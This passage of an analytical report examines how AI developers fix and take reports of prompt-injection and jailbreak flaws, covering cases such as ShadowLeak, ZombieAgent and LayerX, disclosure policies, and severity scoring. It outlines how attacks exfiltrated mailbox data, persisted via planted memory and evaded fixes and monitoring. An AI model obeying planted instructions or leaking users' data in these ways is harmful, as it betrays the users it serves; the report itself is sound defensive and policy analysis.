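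Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw on 18 June 2025. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August, and Radware (2025) says OpenAI told it of the fix on 3 September. If both dates are right, Radware learned of the fix about a month after the patch.

After the fix, ChatGPT would not add data to the web addresses it opened. Radware got round this by giving it a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character. ChatGPT could then leak text one character at a time by opening the matching addresses unaltered. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that OpenAI was told of this second vulnerability in September 2025 and patched it in mid-December. Radware (2026) announced it as ZombieAgent on 8 January.

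According to the *Ars Technica* article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, reviving the ShadowLeak attack took modest effort. The new version also planted entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so it could persist after the original conversation. The stolen data left from ChatGPT's servers, and the victim's computer showed no sign of a breach.

The first fix removed one way of writing data into a web address, but it left both conditions behind the attack in place. A stranger's email could still direct the agent, and the agent could still contact the stranger's server. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI's broader second fix stops the agent from opening links from emails, with limited exceptions. That rule depends on where a link came from, so an attacker gains nothing by writing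 the link differently. It does not cover other ways an agent might send data out.

### How long the repairs took

The table also lists AgentForger, an OpenAI case found by the security company Zenity. In this attack, an invisible agent carried out instructions that arrived by email and sent back the results. Townsend writes in SecurityWeek that OpenAI accepted the report within a day.

| Flaw and company | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
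|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent chain, OpenAI | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 | Within one business day |
| AgentForger, OpenAI | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 days |
| ShadowLeak, OpenAI | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| ZombieAgent, OpenAI | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | About 3 months |
| Reprompt, Microsoft | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| CoSnitch, Microsoft | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
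| SearchLeak, Microsoft | Date not given | By 4 June 2026 | Unknown |
| Encrypted instructions, xAI | 3 June 2026 | Still working on 19 August 2026 | More than 11 weeks |

Finders chose to publicise these cases, so they are weak evidence about the typical report. But they show that controlling the servers does not guarantee a fast fix. The PHP volunteers and their helpers took 71 days to get from Calif's report to a public release. Microsoft took longer to fix both Reprompt and CoSnitch, even though it did not have to wait for customers to install anything. Both fixes would also have missed the 90-day deadline that Google's Project Zero sets for ordinary software.

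Fixing a vulnerability quickly doesn't prove that the fix works. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in about seven weeks, but Radware had a way around the fix by September.

### What a developer can change

A longer collaboration between OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shows how varied the repairs can be. From May 2025, the institute looked for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards meant to prevent biological misuse of OpenAI's models, and it filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by further training its classifiers. A *classifier* is a separate model that sorts text into categories such as harmless and forbidden. Some of the faults were in the configuration, which let material enter or leave the product without any check by the moderation system,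 so better classifiers would not have fixed them.

Repairs to the harness are often the most dependable way to fix a hijack. Adversa AI argues that stopping its attack on Grok doesn't require changing the model. Among other fixes, it proposes that a separate process with no tools or passwords read untrusted pages and pass only structured data to the main agent. If the user wants to compare prices, the separate process could return a product name and a number, so that other text from the page never reaches the part of the system that can act. The price could still be false, and many tasks need more than a few fields of data. Adversa AI also has a commercial interest, since it sells a security platform for coding agents, which it says blocked the Grok attack when the firm reproduced it on such an agent.

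Another option is to limit what the agent can send out. Adversa AI recommends that the harness ask for confirmation before an agent contacts a new destination, and show the user the exact data that would leave. If no one is there to confirm, the harness should block the contact. This would probably have exposed the Grok attack, in which private details travelled inside a supposed decryption key. But the SearchLeak data left through a destination that Microsoft had approved, and Radware found a way to send data through addresses that looked unchanged. Limits on outgoing traffic also don't stop an attacker from making the agent delete files or approve a payment within the company.

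Developers can add filters quickly because they don't have to change the main model. Anthropic uses a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers to catch jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two kinds of repair to this system. Government testers found that certain false annotations could get a text past the classifiers, and Anthropic patched the weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised the whole harmful exchange. Anthropic decided that blocking this one jailbreak would not be enough, so it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

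A later version of the system works in two stages. A *probe*, which reads the model's internal activity as it processes a conversation, screens all traffic using little computation. When something looks suspicious, a stronger classifier examines both the user's messages and the model's replies. Anthropic reports that the new version adds about 1% more computation and refuses far fewer requests than the old one. Any test of a fix should measure refusals as well as blocked attacks, because a filter that blocks every message would also stop every attack.

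A filter can only stop an attack that it can detect in the text it scans, and the Grok attack exploited this limit. A developer could block all encrypted text that comes with instructions for decrypting it, but Adversa AI advises flagging it for closer review instead.

Retraining changes the model itself, so in principle it can help wherever the model runs, but it is hard to know what the model has learned. NIST describes tests by CAISI in which an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. When the testers developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, the success rate rose dramatically. Training had protected the model against attacks similar to known ones. In a post on strengthening its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI still calls prompt injection an open challenge for agent security.

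The remaining option is to reduce what a hijacked agent can reach. SearchLeak exposed whatever the signed-in employee was allowed to see, because Copilot searched with that employee's permissions. The Next Web suggests that companies tighten access so that Copilot indexes less material. This reduces the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, but it doesn't make a hijack less likely, and it also means the assistant finds less.

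The type of fix also determines how it can be tested. If the harness blocks all traffic to unapproved servers, a tester can examine the rule and try each network route out. As long as the rule works and covers every route, it doesn't matter how persuasive the attacker's text is. If the fix depends on the model's judgement, there is no such rule to examine, so the tester has to attack the model many times and count how often the attacks succeed.

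### What a success rate means

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack works. Suppose an attack has a success rate of 2% after a fix, and each attempt is independent of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 0.98. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.13. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with a probability of about 87%. In general, for a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the probability of at least one success is

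1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Cutting the success rate per attempt from 2% to 0.2% lowers the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds from about 87% to about 18%. But an attacker who can make about 1,000 attempts still has an 87% chance. Someone planting instructions in mass emails may be able to make that many with almost no effort. For someone who must win a victim's trust each time, the same improvement could make the attack impractical.

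The formula also shows how hard it is to confirm a fix. If a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the attack may still work occasionally. An attack with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the test supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. When no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. To support a limit of 0.2%, a tester needs about 1,500 attempts without a success.

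Fixes are hardest to confirm for unreliable attacks, because these often fail even when nothing has been fixed. CAISI's attack chain against ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. If OpenAI had changed nothing, the probability of ten failures in a row would have been about one in a thousand, so ten failed retests would have been persuasive evidence of a fix. If an attack works only 2% of the time, ten retests would all fail about 82% of the time even if the developer had done nothing, so a finder learns very little from a few failed attempts after an update.

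### Attackers who adapt

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt about the next. Real attacks violate these assumptions in several ways.

An average success rate can hide large differences between situations. A rate of 2% might mean that the attack works 2% of the time in every situation, or that it always works in one situation out of 50 and never in the others. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by repeating the attack in a safe situation, but succeeds every time after finding the weak one.

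Attackers also learn from their failures. Government testers working with Anthropic built an automated system that refines attacks step by step, and used it to turn a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Later attempts in such a series are much more dangerous than the first. A developer who tests a fix only by replaying the original attack won't find out whether a refined version still works. Replaying ShadowLeak against the repaired ChatGPT would have had the same limitation.

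A defender can also respond to failed attempts, for example by banning the attacker's account. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI switched off the system that bans abusive accounts and let the testers read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. Real attackers would have had neither advantage. Late in the testing, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks that got past all the safeguards, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably flag an attacker developing such a jailbreak and that it would eventually ban them.

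That reasoning applies better to jailbreaks than to hijacks. A jailbreaker uses their own account, which the developer can close, but in an indirect prompt injection the account belongs to the victim. The attacker can practise elsewhere, perhaps on several accounts or on a similar model, before sending one email.

OpenAI and UK AISI's procedure is a reasonable model for testing a fix. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI also tested later versions of its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. Replaying old attacks shows whether an earlier flaw has come back, and new attacks test whether the fix works beyond the examples that prompted it. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Few independent finders get this kind of access, so most can only retry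 their own attack from outside.

Public competitions are another source of new attacks, since many people with different ideas test the same systems. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition that CAISI ran with Gray Swan and other partners.

### Reading the published robustness figures

Even a very large test has limits. In January 2026 Anthropic's defences reached a record, with no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours of testing, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The attempts were not independent draws from all possible attacks, so dividing three by 198,000 does not give a reliable upper limit, of about one in 66,000, on the success rate. They came from particular testers using the methods they knew, who did still find jailbreaks of narrower scope. In February UK AISI developed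 a new method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for attacking closed models, whose internal parameters outsiders cannot see. The January results cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed if its method had not yet been invented.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak tested on the AI Security Leaderboard of August 2026, but UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in it. Both results can be true because a perfect score covers only the attacks in the test, while the institute's specialists search for new ones. No number of failed attacks can show that a model has no weakness. Results can also depend on which filters were active and how much access the testers had, and the model's name doesn't specify either.

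Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker measures something closer to a hijack, but its figures of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL are the rates at which attackers get through within 15 attacks, not the success rates of single attacks. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to work, the rates per attack would be about 0.16% for Gemini and 17% for Nemotron. Mistaking Gemini's 2.3% for a rate per attack would raise the estimated chance of a success within 15 attacks to about 29%, more than ten times the measured figure.

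By the same calculation, 100 attacks on Gemini would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. That estimate is less certain than the measured 2.3%, because it assumes that attacks remain independent well beyond the 15 that Gray Swan counted. The gap between the two models is wide enough that a company building an agent should clearly care which one it uses. But the company can't tell from a low score whether its own harness has an exit like the one in SearchLeak.

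Developers could publish similar figures for individual repairs. A useful statement would give the attack's success rate before and after the fix, the number of attempts, the version and safeguards tested, and whether the testers could adapt their attacks. It would also report whether the agent still completes ordinary tasks. OpenAI published the rate before its repair of ChatGPT Agent but not the rate after it, and Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak contains neither.

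## Which reports do AI developers accept, and what protects the people who make them?

People who find a flaw can get it fixed only if someone at the company agrees to look at their report. Many companies reject certain kinds of report or give outsiders nowhere to send one. Company rules also determine whether people who report flaws get paid, when they may publish, and whether they have any protection from lawsuits.

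### A study of 264 companies

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They took the companies from nine product lists by the market research firm Gartner, which cover model providers, coding assistants and other AI products. They looked for a reporting channel on bug bounty platforms, through web searches and in *security.txt* files, where websites can list a security contact.

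They found no reporting channel for 96 of the 264 companies (36%). They may have missed a few channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably miss those too. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% published little more than a contact address.

Only 48 companies, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and coded each one by what it covered. To check the coding, two of them coded the same 100 passages separately, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement).

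The percentages for individual attacks count only the times a policy mentioned that attack. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions (71%) and jailbreaking in 3 of 11 (27%). Of all 264 companies, only about 4% explicitly accepted reports of prompt injection and about 1% reports of jailbreaks.

Companies were most consistent about flaws they defined by their result. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine mentions, and exceeding a user's permissions was in scope in all eight. Hijacks often have these results, so people who report them may do better to start with the data that leaked than with the name of the technique.

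Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and preventing them completely may be infeasible. Among the companies that excluded AI flaws of any kind, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the results could not be reproduced reliably. OpenAI objected that model security problems are not standalone flaws it can fix directly. But much of this reasoning applies equally to prompt injection, and most companies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it. The more likely reason they treat jailbreaks differently is that a prompt injection usually harms the company's own customers.

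Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

- *Proactive* companies (46, or 17%) state which AI reports they want or where to send them. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encouraged such reports. Another 29 simply added AI products or attacks to their usual lists, and eight, including OpenAI, directed AI reports to a separate channel without a reward.
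- *Silent* companies (115, or 44%) have a channel but do not mention AI in their policies. They may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code.
- *Restrictive* companies (103, or 39%) are mostly the 96 that have no channel at all. Only seven explicitly refused AI reports.

Among 33 bounty programs with published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for other flaws. Nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

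The researchers also compared the policies with several hundred papers from four security conferences and with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The papers, like the policies, concentrated on technical attacks, which companies usually addressed later than academics did. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copies a model through its public interface, but no vendor stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

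The comparison with incidents is the weakest part of the study, because journalists are much more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about an agent that forwarded somebody's email without their knowledge.

### Current rules at five developers

The study's policy data end in August 2025, and some large developers have changed their rules since then. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that may not count as conventional security flaws, including agent hijacks. It handles some kinds of jailbreak through separate contests, such as its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

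Anthropic divides reports among three programmes on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. The first is a public bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code. The second, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), covers biological jailbreaks and admits only selected applicants. The third covers *cyber jailbreaks*, which get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with forbidden hacking tasks.

The table also covers Google and xAI, as described in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), and Microsoft, as described by Piao and colleagues.

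| Programme | Date of information | Scope | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Agent hijacks that work at least half the time; excludes jailbreaks | Yes |
| OpenAI, contest on ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | One jailbreak that gets answers to ten biological and chemical test questions | Yes |
| Anthropic, public bounty | May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code; excludes jailbreaks and social engineering | Yes |
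| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | August 2026 | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for hacking tasks | No |
| Google | August 2026 | Conventional flaws, such as access to other users' accounts; excludes jailbreaks | Yes |
| Microsoft | August 2025 | AI flaws, ranked on a separate severity scale | Yes |
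| xAI | August 2026 | Conventional flaws; problems with the model go to a safety email address | Yes |

OpenAI's 50% threshold probably saves its staff from spending days trying to reproduce unreliable attacks, but it also excludes some dangerous ones. If a planted email hijacks one agent in ten, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 users can expect about 100 hijacks. The attack chain that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent worked in about half of attempts, so it would barely have qualified.

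GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, requires finders to show a concrete security impact, such as exposing data from someone else's code repository, before it rewards a report that planted text can influence its Copilot assistant. But Anthropic tells finders to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove that it exists. A finder can usually satisfy both companies by attacking a second account of their own.

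Finders can also report some attacks to 0DIN, a Mozilla bounty programme that covers several developers' models. It pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards. It prices attacks on AI applications separately, offering $5,000 to $15,000 for one that makes the application run unauthorised commands.

### The LayerX dispute

In December 2025 the browser security company LayerX reported an attack to AI developers, most of whom refused to treat it as a vulnerability. The attack uses a web page with a custom font that makes the displayed text differ from the underlying text. The user sees instructions that would give an attacker control of their computer, while an assistant that reads only the underlying text finds mostly harmless video game fan fiction. If the user asks whether the instructions are safe to follow, the assistant therefore says yes.

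LayerX tested 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and none detected the threat. This was not a prompt injection in the usual sense, because the assistants did not follow planted instructions or act for the attacker. It fits the definition of a hijack only loosely, since the attacker gains only a false assurance from the assistant.

LayerX published the replies of seven companies. Microsoft accepted the report within a day, asked LayerX to wait the full 90 days before publishing and, according to LayerX, fully addressed the problem. Anthropic closed the report the day it arrived, citing its exclusions for problems with model content and for *social engineering* (deceiving people into doing what an attacker wants). xAI told LayerX to send model issues to its safety address, and OpenAI said the report lacked the required impact.

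The vendors' replies were more varied than LayerX suggests in its summary of the dispute, where it says that every vendor except Microsoft called the attack out of scope. Google initially accepted the report and gave it high priority. It closed the case on 27 January 2026 because it could not identify a scenario that caused significant harm, and it considered the attack too dependent on social engineering. LayerX suspects that a fix would have taken too much effort.

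Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave the fullest argument for rejecting the report. Perplexity said the attacker still has to persuade the user to run the commands, as a reader might follow bad advice from any website. It also said the attack runs no code on its servers, exposes no user data and bypasses no access controls.

LayerX answers that the assistant becomes part of the deception. The user in its scenario is already suspicious and consults the assistant to avoid being tricked. The attacker exploits the user's trust in the assistant by getting it to approve the page. LayerX recommends that assistants compare a page's underlying text with the page as displayed. An assistant that cannot do this should not claim that a page is safe.

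Perplexity is right that the attack crosses no technical boundary, and no company could pay a bounty for every piece of bad advice from a model. But LayerX reported a narrower problem with a reproducible cause and specific fixes. Even the simplest fix, having the assistant tell users that it cannot see the page as they do, would remove the false assurance.

The same report might fare little better today. Anthropic (2026) has replaced the policy it quoted to LayerX, but the new rules keep both exclusions. Under OpenAI's new programme, the attack would probably not count as a hijack, because the agent takes no harmful action. But the programme allows case-by-case rewards for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix, and LayerX could reasonably argue that its attack qualifies.

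### Permission to publish

Finders who report a flaw to Anthropic's public bounty must not reveal even that it exists until they receive written confirmation from the company. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but its rules set no deadline for it to agree. It also promises never to stop finders from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

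Anthropic sets a disclosure deadline when it reports flaws to other vendors. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will wait 30 days, down from 90, before disclosing serious flaws it has reported. It will allow more time when a fix is unusually hard to make or install. Anthropic's own rules don't give outsiders who report flaws to it a comparable deadline to enforce.

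Anthropic's biological programme is much more restrictive. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may reveal that they took part, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The NDA also covers the test questions, the safeguards and information about the models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI, whose NDA covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications.

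### The case against the current jailbreak programmes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that people who find dangerous jailbreaks often have no safe way to report them. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They say many developers offer no official reporting route, and those with one usually require finders to stay silent. Developers also grade the findings themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to understate the severity because a successful jailbreak embarrasses them.

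Some of their evidence comes from personal experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety email address. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Two months later, xAI recommended the same address to LayerX.

Google directs users to the feedback options in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could report a particular harmful answer but not describe the jailbreak method behind it. They received no acknowledgement when they used the thumbs-down option. Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because jailbreaks require long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

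The repairs described earlier give both sides some support. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to a single universal jailbreak, so an individual report can be useful. But testers have kept finding new universal jailbreaks in models with improved safeguards. This supports Google's view that the underlying problem takes longer to solve, though that is a poor reason not to reply to someone who reports a jailbreak.

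The two critics see the sharpest contrast between two of Anthropic's own programmes. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. Participants in the biological programme can do none of these things, although that programme pays and the cyber programme does not.

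Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. Quartz (2026) reported that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, and that Anthropic announced the cyber programme when it brought the model back. The timing supports their explanation, but the type of harm may matter too. Defenders can often patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model helps to find, but no similar fix protects people from a biological weapon. This could justify keeping prompts and harmful answers secret indefinitely, but it seems a weaker reason to make participants get permission before saying that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

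Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) can also delay other developers' repairs. If a biological jailbreak works on several companies' models, a finder who has signed an NDA with one company may need its consent before warning the others.

Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty but provides an email address for reporting them, which is open to people who have not joined the biological programme. It asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. The critics therefore go too far when they write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to disclose a chemical or biological jailbreak safely to developers. However, Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI shows that researchers who have an address to write to may not get an answer.

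The critics also suggest that some developers ignore reports because a record of known dangers could help someone sue them for negligence. They cite legal scholarship on this risk and OpenAI's support for a bill limiting developers' liability. OpenAI later withdrew that support. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible motive, but this evidence does not show that it explains xAI's silence or any other particular case.

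The immediate proposals are fairly modest. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish their grading criteria, ideally offer an independent appeal, and accept reports on all the main types of harm year-round. Anthropic's biological programme already takes submissions year-round, so it would mainly change its confidentiality terms and grading.

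Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute have also supported adapting vulnerability disclosure to attacks that bypass AI safeguards. Their 2025 advice includes defining a clear scope and making reports easy to reproduce. OpenAI's public programme has a clear scope because it describes the kind of hijack that qualifies and how reliably the attack must work, which finders would have to guess if they were given only an email address.

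### Safe harbour

Jailbreak researchers especially need legal protection, because testing whether a model will produce forbidden content usually means asking for it, which breaks the developer's usage policy. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour terms in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not.

Anthropic's public bounty promises no legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules. They must leave other people's accounts alone, keep no data they collect, and avoid disrupting the service. They also may not demand payment before disclosing a vulnerability or threaten to publish irresponsibly. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher has met the conditions, so the promise is weaker than one an independent body could enforce.

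Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that such promises clearly cover jailbreaks when the same policies exclude them. Anthropic's policy, for example, protects research into "vulnerabilities" that follows the policy, but it excludes jailbreaks from the programme while inviting people to report them by email. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that extends the same protection to those emails.

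A developer also can't make promises on behalf of others. An agent under test might read email stored by one company and open a website run by another, and neither company has agreed to the test. OpenAI tells people who test connections through MCP, a standard for linking models to outside tools, to follow the other companies' terms of service. A developer's promise also can't prevent a public prosecutor from bringing a case. Preventing that would require a change in the law or in prosecutors' own policies.

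In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers for testing their models (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). The promise about accounts matters because a researcher's activity can look much like that of the attackers whose accounts developers ban.

Attackers could claim to be researchers, so Anthropic vets applicants to its biological programme and gives those it accepts a separate, free way to access the model for authorised tests. They can then attack the safeguards without pretending to be ordinary customers, but only after signing the NDA.

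## How is a flaw's severity judged, and how do other affected developers learn of it?

A developer that accepts a report has to decide how urgently to fix the flaw. The same attack may work on other companies' products, so those companies need to know about it too. The software industry uses CVSS scores to rate severity, and CVE numbers and coordinators to help inform affected companies, but these tools suit some attacks on AI models much better than others.

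### What a CVE entry can express

A CVE entry works best when a flaw belongs to one product and has a definite effect. SearchLeak, the data leak through Microsoft's Copilot, fits this description well, and its CVE number lets Microsoft, Varonis and their customers know they are discussing the same flaw.

The CVE format is less suited to a technique that works on several models to different degrees. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "API System Instructions" Tactic*, from Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN, describes a jailbreak that imitates an application's own instructions to the model. 0DIN gives it test scores of 73 on DeepSeek V3, 64 on Grok 2 and 41 on GPT-4o. A CVE entry can mark each model as affected or unaffected, but it has no standard field for how well the attack works on each.

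### One hijack, three scores

The usual CVSS figure, the *base score*, combines how easy an attack is with how much harm it does. This example uses version 3.1 of the standard instead of the newer version 4.0 because 3.1's formula is simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose the email assistant from the earlier example summarises new mail every morning without being asked, and can search the employee's whole mailbox and send messages. A stranger sends the employee an email that makes the assistant forward confidential files.

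Four inputs describe how easy the attack is. The attacker can be anywhere on the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and needs no help from the victim (0.85). The product of these four values and a constant, 8.22, is 3.89.

Three more inputs describe the harm to confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*, whether the attacker can alter anything) and availability (*A*, whether the system keeps working). Each is none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56). Here the loss of confidentiality is high, because the attacker can get at the whole mailbox. The loss of integrity is low, because the attacker can send false messages but change little else, and there is no loss of availability. The formula for impact is

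6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)],

which comes to 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1), or 4.22.

The last input, *scope*, records whether the damage spreads to systems outside the flawed component's authority. The example assumes it does not, since the assistant uses only the access the firm gave it. The two results add up to just over 8.1, which CVSS rounds up to 8.2. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and higher scores are critical.

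The table shows what happens if the firm changes only the assistant's permissions.

| What the assistant can do | Loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Read new mail and show the employee a plain-text summary | None, low, none | 5.3 (medium) |
| Also search the whole mailbox and send messages | High, low, none | 8.2 (high) |
| Also run commands on the employee's computer | High, high, high | 9.8 (critical) |

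The model, the planted email and the chance that the model follows the email's instructions are the same in every row. A developer that rents a model to thousands of firms therefore has no single correct score for its weakness to planted instructions. CVSS partly allows for this by letting a firm recalculate the score for its own installation, but the firm has to know what its agents can reach. Kumari's *AI jailbreak* reports similar advice from Microsoft to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

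Success rates fit the base score less well. Its main allowance for an unreliable attack is the input for special conditions, which has only two settings. Choosing the setting for harder attacks lowers the middle score from 8.2 to 6.5. Analysts could reasonably disagree about which setting suits an attack that works half the time, or one that works once in 500 attempts. The lower score might also understate the risk to a firm whose attackers can send planted instructions in bulk.

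CVSS is similarly crude about human approval. If the employee has to approve each outgoing message, the middle score falls from 8.2 to 7.1 because the attack now needs the victim's help. The drop is the same whether the employee reads the messages or approves them all without looking.

### The Frontier Model Forum's scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks that defeat a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS and describes four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 3.

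| Dimension | What a 0 means | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | The model is about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to keep steering the model | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
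| Ease of discovery | Finding the jailbreak takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two dimensions measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together, the four give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. For example, a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic gives attackers little they can't already buy on the black market, so it rates low however easy it is to use.

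A jailbreak's rating can fall as other tools improve, because it is judged against the tools available at the time. A draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, which closely resembles the Forum's framework, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging library. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today the same result would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies helping Anthropic with its draft.

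Ratings can also rise without any change to the model. In Anthropic's version, a technique can score zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the full score once it is public. Assessors can never lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other findings.

The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its framework before then. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks by opaque criteria. A public scale would partly address this, although developers could still do the grading themselves.

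The framework would probably give the email hijack a capability gain of zero at all three levels of permission, because the attacker gains no hacking ability that the model's safeguards were supposed to withhold. In the middle case, the assistant only searches a mailbox and sends a message, which are its normal jobs. A zero means that the flaw belongs under the platform's ordinary policies and standard cybersecurity ratings, and the Forum stresses that such a flaw can still do harm. The hijack would therefore be rated with CVSS, which can reflect the loss of the mailbox but not the attack's success rate. The Forum's scale would become useful if the planted instructions also got the agent to do something its cyber safeguards forbid, such as writing malware.

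None of the Forum's four dimensions counts how many companies' models share a weakness. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does:

10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*).

*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models are vulnerable, and *M* is the share of tested models that are vulnerable. *R* is the share of forbidden subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique, and *F* is the average fidelity of the answers it produces. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95. 0DIN uses the formula to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month. The formula does not include an agent's permissions, so it would give the three versions of the email assistant the same score.

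### One technique, eight products

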